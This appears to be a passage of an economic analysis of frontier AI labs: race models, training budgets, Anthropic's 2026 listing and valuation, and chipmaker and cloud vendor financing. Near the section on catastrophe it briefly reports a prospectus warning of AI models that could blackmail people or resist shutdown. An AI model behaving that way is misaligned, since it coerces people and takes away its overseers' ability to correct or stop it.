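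*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and decide only when to stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. For example, if another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 10% while its rival stood still, and the yearly risk of disaster is 6%, the firm keeps advancing.

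If the firms can see each other stop, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. If they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. In this model, rivalry can therefore lead firms to train more generations of AI systems than a single firm would, even if it doesn't raise the cost of each one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* adds a delay before a lab's private advances become visible to others and start to earn money.

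Rivalry can also lead firms to invest earlier. A firm facing an uncertain market normally has reason to wait for better information before it builds, but waiting is worth much less if a competitor might take the market in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race for human-level AI and finds that neither player waits even if a catastrophe would be more damaging, because each expects that if it holds back, its opponent will go ahead and either win or cause the catastrophe anyway.

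*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) deals more directly with budgets. It compares training a model to educating a worker, and assumes that a model's value rises exponentially with its skill. Under that assumption, firms invest as much money as they can raise. Google's plan to invest $185 billion in AI in 2026, more than its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion, fits this prediction. Anthropic's large cash reserve and cautious orders fit it less well.

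### One prize or several

Most of these models have a single winner, but Amodei expects high entry costs to leave a few AI companies in the market. He told Patel that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. He compared AI to a Cournot market, in which a few producers each decide how much to sell and the price depends on the total. Their margins stay above zero because each firm knows that selling more would lower the price of everything it sells.

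A standard version of the model, with identical products and a linear demand curve, shows the size of the effect. The figures in the table are for a market where a monopolist would earn $100 billion a year before training costs.

| Firms | Profit per firm before training, $ billion | Combined profit before training, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 44 | 89 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 |

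If staying at the frontier cost each firm $20 billion a year, three firms would each make $5 billion and a fourth would lose $4 billion, so the fourth would have good reason to stay out, as Amodei predicts. A larger market supports more firms. *Power Couple?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of AI developers, where a small market has room for only one.

But the $20 billion isn't fixed. If a better model attracts customers from rivals, each firm has a reason to spend more, and all three could end up spending the full $25 billion they each earn. The Cournot model explains why margins on serving customers stay positive, but not why they should exceed training costs. Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and they weren't making a profit. Amodei replied that training costs would level off, but the contest models give a reason to doubt that competition will let those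 costs level off low enough for the firms to profit.

Sharing the market doesn't necessarily reduce spending either. Tullock's formula gives the same spending if pᵢ is a lab's share of the market instead of its chance of winning all of it, because a one-in-three chance of $1 trillion is worth a third of $1 trillion on average. Spending depends on how many customers switch when one lab spends more. Amodei's point about differentiation is therefore stronger than his point about the number of firms. If some customers prefer Claude's way of working, a slightly better GPT won't win them over, and r is lower.

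User data could help one lab take most of the market. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a better model attracts more users, whose feedback helps the lab improve it further. If labs learn from new data faster than old data loses its value, one gradually takes nearly the whole market, even if they start out equal. The evidence so far is against a strong effect. OpenAI had a far larger audience than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue. About half of the firms that buy AI on Ramp pay both labs.

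A second prize makes the contest less expensive. Suppose three labs compete for first place as before, and the two losers then compete for second place on the basis of what they have already spent. If first place is worth V₁, second V₂ and third V₃, each lab spends

x = r × (4V₁ + V₂ − 5V₃) / 18

Extra spending makes first place much more likely, second place slightly more likely and third place less likely, so V₃ has a minus sign. The table again shows spending per lab, with the total in brackets, for different ways of dividing the same $1 trillion.

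| First, second and third prize, $ billion | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 0, 0 | 222 (667) | 333 (1,000) |
| 700, 300, 0 | 172 (517) | 258 (775) |
| 500, 500, 0 | 139 (417) | 208 (625) |
| 500, 300, 200 | 72 (217) | 108 (325) |

Splitting the prize equally between two winners reduces spending by more than a third, even though the total is the same. A reward for third place reduces spending much further, because a lab loses less by coming last. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned 63% of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, a split between those in the second and third rows of the table. Labs should spend less in a market like that than in one with a single winner, as long as they expect the shares to last.

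The saving shrinks when more labs compete for the same prizes. With r at 1, five labs competing for two equal prizes would spend $675 billion in total, slightly more than three labs would spend competing for one. The frontier premium goes mostly to the few labs near the top, so SpaceX, Meta and others may be spending to join that group even if they don't expect to lead it.

### Inferring the prize from the spending

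Labs' budgets alone don't show how large a prize the labs expect. If each of three labs spends $150 billion on research over several years, Tullock's formula implies that a single prize is worth $1.35 trillion when r is 0.5, $675 billion when r is 1, and $450 billion when r is 1.5. With two equal prizes and r at 0.5, the total is about $2.2 trillion, almost five times the lowest of these estimates. Gan's model has the same problem. His assumed research share determines only the product of κ and π, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed would produce the same race as a smaller one that depends on it strongly.

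Growth in spending is also hard to interpret. In Tullock's contest, spending rises in proportion to the prize, so a fourfold increase would mean that labs expect a prize four times as large. But in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, spending rises with the square of the prize, so the same increase would mean that labs expect a prize only twice as large. Compute also gets more expensive when many labs want it at once, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

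A lab's spending suggests the least it thinks the prize is worth. A lab with a one-in-three chance of winning shouldn't spend $150 billion unless it thinks the prize is worth at least $450 billion. But this minimum depends on what the lab believes its odds are. If three labs each think they have a 50% chance, each could justify spending $150 billion on a prize of only $300 billion, and together they would spend $450 billion. The minimum is also unreliable if executives are spending other people's money or want to lead for reasons other than profit.

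A lab's spending may not always be evidence of a race. Anthropic spent roughly half of its gross profit on R&D compute in early 2026, and a lab without rivals might spend the same share if better models raised its profits enough. OpenAI's budget made sense only if it expected much larger profits later, but its accounts can't show whether it expected them to come from better products or from beating its rivals.

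## Training spending as a bet on transformative AI

The largest profits that labs hope for would come from transformative AI, which could do most economically valuable work. If a lab has a fair chance of automating much of that work, this year's revenue is a poor measure of what training is worth, just as a drug company's current sales are a poor measure of the value of a drug it is still testing.

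### The expected value of the bet

The argument is a calculation of expected value:

expected value = p × V × s / (r × (1 + r)ᵗ)

Here p is the probability of success, V is the value the technology then creates each year, s is the share of that value one lab keeps as profit, t is the delay in years and r is the yearly return investors require. Dividing by r converts an endless stream of yearly profits into a lump sum, and the last term discounts that sum for the delay.

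Suppose V is $20 trillion a year, half of the $40 trillion that knowledge workers earn worldwide, a figure Cape Fear Advisors quote from Anthropic's prospectus. Suppose also that the lab has a 20% chance of success and would keep 2% of V, that profits would begin after five years, and that investors require a 10% annual return. A successful lab would earn $400 billion a year, which would be worth $4 trillion when the profits begin and $2.5 trillion today. A 20% chance of that is worth about $500 billion.

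The table changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Low to high | Expected value, $ billion | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 5% to 50% | 124 to 1,240 | 10 |
| Value created each year | $5 trillion to $40 trillion | 124 to 990 | 8 |
| Share the lab keeps | 0.2% to 10% | 50 to 2,480 | 50 |
| Delay | 10 years to 2 years | 310 to 660 | 2 |

Doubling the probability, the value or the share doubles the result. The share matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. It could be 0.2% if innovators together keep 2% and ten companies split that equally, or 10% if one lab has a lasting lead. Another year's delay lowers the result by only 9%, but that figure leaves out the risk that a lab with fixed payments goes bankrupt while it waits.

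The case for training spending depends on how much it improves the odds of success, so a bet worth $500 billion doesn't by itself justify spending $500 billion. If success is worth $2.5 trillion to a lab, an extra $50 billion of training is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least two percentage points. Nobody can measure such a change, so the argument can be used to support almost any budget. Current revenue is useful as evidence, because fast growth suggests that V is large and steep price cuts suggest that s is small.

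### What the labs tell investors

Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to imagine AI companies not earning trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. He was about 90% confident that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and gave roughly even odds that it would take one to three years. In his slow scenario, it arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

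Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $120 billion in autumn 2026. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, they would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than they have grown so far. Amodei's forecast therefore allows for their growth to slow, but much less than it usually does in companies of this size.

Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In the formula, closing the loop would shorten the delay and could raise the lab's share by making its lead last. If every lab closes the loop at about the same time, it would only shorten the delay.

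OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its goal as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company used to warn investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after such AI arrived. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The market sizes in investor presentations are less informative. In August 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its market was worth $30 trillion, about as much as the yearly output of the United States. Analysts quoted in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) considered the figure as much marketing as mathematics. The $40 trillion in the prospectus consists of wages, which roughly measure what the work is worth today. Customers will pay only a fraction of that for software that helps with the work or replaces it.

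### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, formalizes the argument. It simulates an economy that divides its output between consumption, ordinary investment and investment in AI. Money spent on AI buys "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More compute for training lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, and more compute for inference provides more AI workers for those tasks. Automation raises output, and the economy puts part of the extra output into more AI.

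Growth can accelerate in this loop, but building chip factories and data centres quickly costs more, energy is limited, and tasks that AI can't yet do become bottlenecks. Users choose whether to assume that workers displaced by AI all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force.

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes every decision, aiming to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how much compute automation requires. How much the world should invest depends on inputs that users set, but uncertainty about how much compute automation needs tends to reduce investment. A planner who ignores some of the wider benefits of research invests too little.

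The example above shows how large the planner's budget can be. If automation creates $20 trillion a year, starting in five years, bringing it forward by one year is worth about $12 trillion today.

| Who decides | Most they would pay to bring automation forward by a year, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Planner, certain of success | 12,400 |
| Planner, 20% chance of success | 2,500 |
| Lab that keeps 2% of the value, certain of success | 250 |
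| Lab that keeps 2% of the value, 20% chance of success | 50 |

The planner with a 20% chance would pay more than three times the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on AI in 2026. The lab facing the same odds would pay $50 billion, the amount OpenAI planned to spend on compute that year. So even a very high figure from a model like *GATE* is compatible with labs' current budgets, or with smaller ones. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, but a lab's return depends on that competition.

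Epoch AI lists other limitations of *GATE*. The model leaves out the supply and quality of training data, as well as productivity growth unrelated to AI. It treats all improvements in algorithms as a single quantity and uses a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work may appear as old ones disappear. Leaving out training data probably makes automation look too easy, but the effects of the other simplifications are harder to predict.

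### What Anthropic's shareholders paid for

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each to raise $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97, on a day when worries about AI pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

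The opening valuation implies about 18 billion shares, which would be worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed only $1.27 trillion at a share price of $96, which implies about 13 billion shares. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* describes a similar pair of valuations from before the listing. The gap probably comes from shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. Those shares will have a claim on future profits, so the higher valuation is better for judging what buyers paid.

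Suppose investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and want a return of 10% a year, and the company pays no dividends for ten years. It must then be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 25 times annual after-tax profit, Anthropic needs to earn $156 billion after tax, or $195 billion before tax at a 20% rate. The table converts this profit into revenue and shows the effect of a lower multiple.

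| Price investors pay in 2036 | Revenue needed at a 27.5% operating margin, $ billion | Revenue needed at a 40% operating margin, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times after-tax profit | 710 | 490 |
| 17 times after-tax profit | 1,040 | 720 |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 24% a year for a decade to get from October's run-rate of about $80 billion to $710 billion. Amazon's revenue grew 23% a year between 2013 and 2023, from $74 billion to $575 billion, but its operating margin in 2023 was only about 6%. Anthropic would have to match one of the best decades any large company has had, at more than four times Amazon's margin. If investors wanted a return of 15% a year, which might be more appropriate for such a young company, the required revenue would rise to $1.1 trillion.

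The finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion by forecasting its cash flows. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), he assumed revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74%. That is close to the lower left cell of the table, so he and the stock market agree on the price if his revenue forecast is right. His revenue forecast was $1.5 trillion in his best case and $200 billion in his worst. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), he adds that nobody knows whether companies will cut spending on AI agents in a recession, and that Anthropic's five largest customers provide a quarter of its revenue.

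Other estimates differ mainly in what they assume about growth:

- Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, multiplies revenue in 2028 by a profit margin and by the price investors pay per dollar of profit. With a 30% margin and a multiple of 30, $1.5 trillion requires revenue of $167 billion, about twice the October run-rate.
- Cape Fear Advisors calculate returns for a buyer at $2 trillion. If revenue reaches $82 billion next year and then grows at the pace of Alphabet's best decade, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than on US government bonds. If it reaches $193 billion, the return is 11.4% to 13.9%. At $1.5 trillion, each return would be about three points higher.
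- The research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic may be worth $144 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*. Anthropic's prospectus later showed $131 billion in cash and investments, so this estimate leaves almost nothing for the business itself.

The $82 billion case already looks too pessimistic, because the October run-rate was nearly that high. But Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, objects to all such calculations, arguing that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and that nobody can forecast this industry five years ahead. He is right that the calculations can't establish what Anthropic is worth, but they can still show what a buyer has to believe.

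Investors who bought at $83 didn't have to believe in transformative AI. Revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion would make Anthropic one of the largest companies in the world, but it equals only 1% to 3% of knowledge workers' wages. A company could plausibly earn that by selling tools that make people more productive.

But the price leaves little room for failure. It is an average over good and bad outcomes, so if Anthropic has only an even chance of succeeding and is otherwise worth nothing, it needs twice the revenue in the table if it succeeds, or $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Betting on that much revenue starts to resemble a bet on transformative AI. An investor who thinks the ordinary business is worth $500 billion, and that transformative AI would make Anthropic worth $2.5 trillion, needs to put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% to justify the price.

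OpenAI's valuation requires similar growth from a weaker starting point. Its March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, about 21 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with about 19 times the October run-rate for Anthropic. On the assumptions in the upper left cell of the table, OpenAI would need about $400 billion of revenue in 2036, or 26% growth a year. It would also need an operating margin of 27.5%, whereas in 2025 it lost more than its entire revenue. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and Damodaran doubts it can do so at $1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *专家警示：AI龙头明年迎来“现实检验”，OpenAI万亿上市难度很大！* (2026). The two companies can't both reach their targets by taking customers from each other, and justifying spending across the industry would take even more revenue. The estimates compared in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) put the requirement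 at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year by 2030.

### How much of the value labs can keep

Competition may pass most of AI's value on to its users. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% at first, but these profits shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up.

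This makes Anthropic's share price look harder to justify. If Anthropic keeps 2.2% of the value it creates, it has to create about $7 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of US output, to earn $156 billion. If it keeps 20%, it has to create only $800 billion. So the price is compatible with an ordinary software business only if Anthropic keeps a far larger share than innovators usually have. At the historical share, the price requires something close to transformative AI.

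Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, including many innovations that were easy to copy, and a company with strong protection from copying can do much better. Baker (2026) argues in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* that AI labs have little protection, because cheap Chinese open-weight models can do most of what customers want. He concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot reach the trillion dollars or more of yearly revenue he thinks they need. His claim that almost nobody has a use for frontier models is wrong, since most of what Ramp's customers spend with the two labs goes to those models. But a few firms account for most of that spending, and the rest of the economy may well choose cheaper models.

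Scarce compute could keep prices high even for a lab without a technical lead. If AI can do work worth $50 an hour and chips are scarce, customers will bid the price up to nearly $50, however little the chips cost to run. Most of that gain goes to whoever controls the chips. Anthropic's suppliers benefited when it bought short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. A lab with long fixed-price contracts keeps more of the gain because its compute costs don't rise with the prices it charges. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are therefore partly a bet that compute will stay scarce. If compute becomes plentiful, competitors that buy it for less will undercut a lab still paying the old price.

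A lasting lead would help more. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but argues that no single model needs to keep its value, so investors should ask which lab can stay ahead. He also points out that companies have built trillion-dollar businesses on free technologies such as email. That comparison is less encouraging for labs than he suggests, because the profits went to companies that built services on email, not to the people who designed it.

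How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. With a required return of 10%, an extra profit that shrinks by 20% a year is worth a third as much as one that lasts forever. If the profit halves every six to twelve months, as PitchBook estimates for a lead on benchmarks, it is worth only 7% to 13% as much as a permanent one. A lab can renew its lead by training new models, but it has to pay for each of them, and competition may raise that cost until little profit remains. AI that improves AI could make a lead grow instead of shrink, which is why it matters so much to Anthropic's case.

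Labs could also use their best models themselves and sell what the models produce, much as Patel imagined AI systems starting their own companies. A lab that discovered a drug could keep far more of its value than one that sold tokens to the discoverer, but it would have to bring the drug to market itself, in competition with its own customers. Amodei, though, expects much of the value of curing diseases to go to patients, and leaves open how the AI company and the drug company would divide the rest.

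### When success doesn't reach shareholders

The formula assumes that shareholders receive the lab's profits if the technology succeeds. That assumption becomes less safe the more completely the technology succeeds. A company that automated a large part of human labour would be an obvious target for special taxes, price controls or public ownership, especially if many voters had lost their jobs.

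Investors already pay attention to politics. The Nasdaq index fell by nearly 6% in one day shortly after the US elections on 3 November 2026. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) calls the results a catalyst for that week's turbulence. Stan notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027 and that Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei about the listing's risks to the financial system. The fall is weak evidence about long-term policy, because stocks had risen the day after the election and investors had other reasons to sell.

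Anthropic's structure also limits shareholders' claims. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. If Anthropic decided to give away much of the value of a cure or slow down a dangerous project, ordinary shareholders could do little about it. OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025.

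A catastrophe is the most extreme way the payoff could disappear. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of models that could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks" to society, according to The Register, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*.

These possibilities reduce the expected value only in the outcomes that matter most. In the example, suppose governments take half the profits after a success, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. The bet is then worth about $225 billion instead of $500 billion. This calculation counts a catastrophe only as the loss of the shareholders' investment and leaves out the harm to everyone else. An extra percentage point of risk therefore costs shareholders at most $15 billion on shares worth $1.5 trillion.

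## Training paid for by chipmakers and cloud companies

Chipmakers and cloud companies also buy shares in AI labs. Unlike other shareholders, they soon get much of the money back, because the labs spend it on chips and computing. Economists call it vendor financing when a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that uses the money to buy from that supplier. Critics call the AI deals circular.

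### How an investment comes back as sales

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, which gives the chipmaker a 75% gross margin, about the same as Nvidia's. The lab spreads its $10 billion cost over five years. All amounts are before tax.

| | Chipmaker | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the shares | −10 | +10 |
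| Payment for the chips | +10 | −10 |
| Cost of making the chips | −2.5 | 0 |
| Change in cash | −2.5 | 0 |
| What it now owns | Shares valued at 10 | Chips valued at 10 |
| Revenue | 10 | 0 |
| Profit in the first year | 7.5 | −2 |

The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of profit, although no AI user has paid anyone. It has in effect swapped $2.5 billion of cash for shares that it values at $10 billion. If the lab fails, the chipmaker writes off the shares, and its $7.5 billion profit becomes a $2.5 billion loss. If the lab uses the chips to serve paying customers, the shares may turn out to be worth the price.

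An ordinary investor who pays $10 billion for shares in a lab needs them to be worth at least that much to break even. The chipmaker breaks even if they are worth $2.5 billion, so it can support a lab that other investors would refuse. This holds only if the chipmaker couldn't have sold the same chips to someone else. When chips are scarce, another buyer would have paid $10 billion for them, so the investment costs the chipmaker the full amount.

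A cloud company gets its money back more slowly than a chipmaker. If it invests $10 billion in a lab that agrees to rent $10 billion of computing over five years, the whole contract enters its order book at once, but it records only about $2 billion of revenue a year. It also has to buy chips and buildings from other companies first. If those cost $7 billion, it has in effect paid $7 billion for its shares in the lab, compared with $2.5 billion for the chipmaker.

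### The forms that supplier money takes

| Form | What the supplier provides | How the supplier can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for shares | Money, which the lab may spend elsewhere | The lab's shares lose value |
| Cloud credits | Computing instead of money | The same, though credits cost the supplier less than their face value |
| Share warrants | The right to buy the supplier's own shares cheaply | Its existing shareholders own less of the company |
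| Leases | Equipment that the lab pays for over several years | The lab stops paying and nobody else wants the equipment |
| Guarantees | A promise to cover some losses of lenders or landlords | The lab defaults |
| Revenue sharing | Computing or capital, partly in return for a share of the lab's sales | The lab sells less than expected |

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, used warrants in its October 2025 deal with OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips and can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as it meets deployment targets and AMD's share price rises. The last portion requires a share price of $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's other shareholders would bear that cost. Accountants treat the warrants much like a discount and subtract their value from AMD's sales, so warrants inflate revenue less than a cash investment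 does.

Guarantees need no cash at the start, so they can be very large. The US Federal Reserve examined them for the first time in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed counted over $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts at seven big technology companies, and another $1 trillion of leases that had not started. None of this appears as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The total is a maximum, and much of it is for computing that the companies will use themselves.

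### What suppliers announced and what they paid

The table separates the announcements from what followed. Most of the dates and amounts for Anthropic's investors come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and those for Amazon's earlier investments come from filings that Cape Fear Advisors collected. The rest come from company announcements and press reports.

| Supplier and lab | Announced | Signed or paid | Later changes or conditions |
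|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13 billion of investment, from 2019 | $11.6 billion paid by September 2025; OpenAI signed for $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, September 2025 | Letter of intent only | Replaced by $30 billion for shares in early 2026; guarantee for an Ohio campus in August |
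| AMD, OpenAI | Six gigawatts of chips, plus warrants | Signed | First gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Oracle, OpenAI | $300 billion of computing over about five years | Signed; most payments still to come | Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the capacity |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $50 billion, February 2026 | $15 billion in the first instalment | $35 billion depends on conditions |
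| Amazon, Anthropic | $8 billion from 2023 to 2025; up to $25 billion more in April 2026 | $13 billion | Up to $20 billion depends on milestones |
| Google, Anthropic | About $3 billion by 2025; up to $40 billion more in April 2026 | About $13 billion | Up to $30 billion depends on targets |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, November 2025 | A portion in February 2026 | Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
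| Nvidia, Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, November 2025 | A portion in February 2026 | – |
| SpaceX, Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month of rented computing | Signed; SpaceX made no investment | Later enlarged to about $3.1 billion a month |

Nvidia's planned $100 billion for OpenAI was the largest announced sum and proved the least reliable. Nvidia had planned to pay in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia replaced the plan with a share purchase less than a third of the size.

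Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is tied more closely to purchases than a simple investment would be. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon has agreed to a credit facility that Anthropic can use as Amazon delivers computing. This facility is probably the $20 billion in the table. Anthropic could therefore borrow from Amazon just as it must start paying Amazon for new capacity. The facility expires in about May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

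Oracle and SpaceX, by contrast, sell computing to labs without financing them. inter.capital valued SpaceX's original agreement with Anthropic at up to $45 billion, all of which Anthropic would pay to a competitor. Oracle can still be part of a longer loop in which Nvidia buys OpenAI shares, OpenAI uses the cash to rent computing from Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips to provide it.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

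Nvidia's largest promise to a lab is for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described talks in July about a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion to finance the chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day when the first reports appeared, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The agreement the companies signed on 17 August capped the guarantee at $105 billion.

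SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would be the exclusive supplier of AI computing there. Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of the eight planned, and it can choose whether to support the rest. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company some months earlier.

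Nvidia's guarantee involves both OpenAI's rent and the value of the Ohio buildings, but press accounts disagree about which it covers. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes a guarantee of the buildings' value, while *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (State of AI, 2026) emphasises the rent. Nvidia owes money only if OpenAI fails to pay, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease. It then pays the difference between the guaranteed value and what the site fetches from a new tenant or buyer. If the guaranteed value is $80 billion and the site fetches $60 billion, Nvidia pays $20 billion.

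OpenAI has promised to reimburse whatever Nvidia pays, but Nvidia would probably get little back if OpenAI went bankrupt. The promise still has some value, because OpenAI might miss payments during a temporary cash shortage or a dispute and recover later. State of AI therefore goes slightly too far in treating the promise as worthless on the grounds that it takes effect only when OpenAI can't pay.

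The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating, so it seems meant mainly to let SB Energy borrow against Nvidia's credit until OpenAI's is good enough. Nvidia's obligations start with the leases, from 2028, so the August deal required little money from Nvidia in 2026 apart from the $1.5 billion investment.

Nvidia has a strong reason to accept the risk. Huang estimated that each generation of chips at the site would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a 75% gross margin, that is $113 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than Nvidia's maximum loss on the guarantee. But OpenAI or its partners still have to find the money for the chips, and a default before they had bought a full generation would leave Nvidia much less profit to offset its loss.

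Nvidia has meanwhile tried to bring in outside money. In August it announced plans with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, though it described them as "subject to definitive agreements". If the plans succeed, insurers, credit funds and other lenders will bear more of the losses from a default.

### How much of the labs' money comes from suppliers

OpenAI depends on its suppliers much more than Anthropic does. Its March 2026 funding round totalled $122 billion, of which Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Together they accounted for 66% of the round, or 52% excluding the $35 billion that Amazon would pay only if OpenAI met certain conditions.

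Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing. About $26 billion of that came from Amazon and Google, and Microsoft and Nvidia paid part of another $15 billion. These suppliers had therefore provided between $26 billion and $41 billion, or 18% to 29% of the total. The listing raised another $81.3 billion. If the suppliers bought none of those shares, their portion of the total fell to between 12% and 18%.

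Even these shares overstate how much of Anthropic's training suppliers have paid for so far, because customers covered most of its compute bill. OpenAI's customers covered only 38% of its costs in 2025, so investors and suppliers had far more influence on how much it could spend.

Some of the labs' revenue also comes from their investors. Microsoft and SoftBank bought $1.17 billion of services from OpenAI in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That was 9% of OpenAI's revenue. PitchBook considers Anthropic exposed in a similar way, because Amazon and Google are its largest investors and revenue counterparties. But most of the sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds go to outside businesses, so that money enters the industry from customers.

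OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025, more than Microsoft had invested in it in total since 2019. About 81% of OpenAI's direct cost of earning revenue that year went to Microsoft. Much of the money came from customers and other investors, especially SoftBank, so the payments can't have been just Microsoft's own money coming back.

### How much of the suppliers' business depends on a few labs

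Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted future business at the end of 2025, 45% of it from OpenAI. Oracle had $523 billion at the end of November 2025, about 57% of it from a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed AI contracts counted by AIStockWire.

Nvidia's dependence is harder to measure because labs mostly use its chips through cloud companies. Its data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 were $107.6 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) attributes $60.1 billion of this to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The second group's purchases grew 195% in a year, which implies growth of about 71% for the hyperscalers.

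Estrada (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief also stressed the breadth of its customers in August, when about half of its data-centre business came from outside the hyperscalers. But sales to smaller clouds don't prove that Nvidia depends less on the labs, because CoreWeave, one of these clouds, rents computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the Ohio deal, Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of leases for such partners in return for warrants.

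Direct investment can explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's investments of $30 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic together equal about 9% of one year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. They could fund at most that share of a single year's sales, because the labs also spend on staff and on other companies' chips. Guarantees could support much larger purchases, but the chips for Ohio won't contribute to sales for some time.

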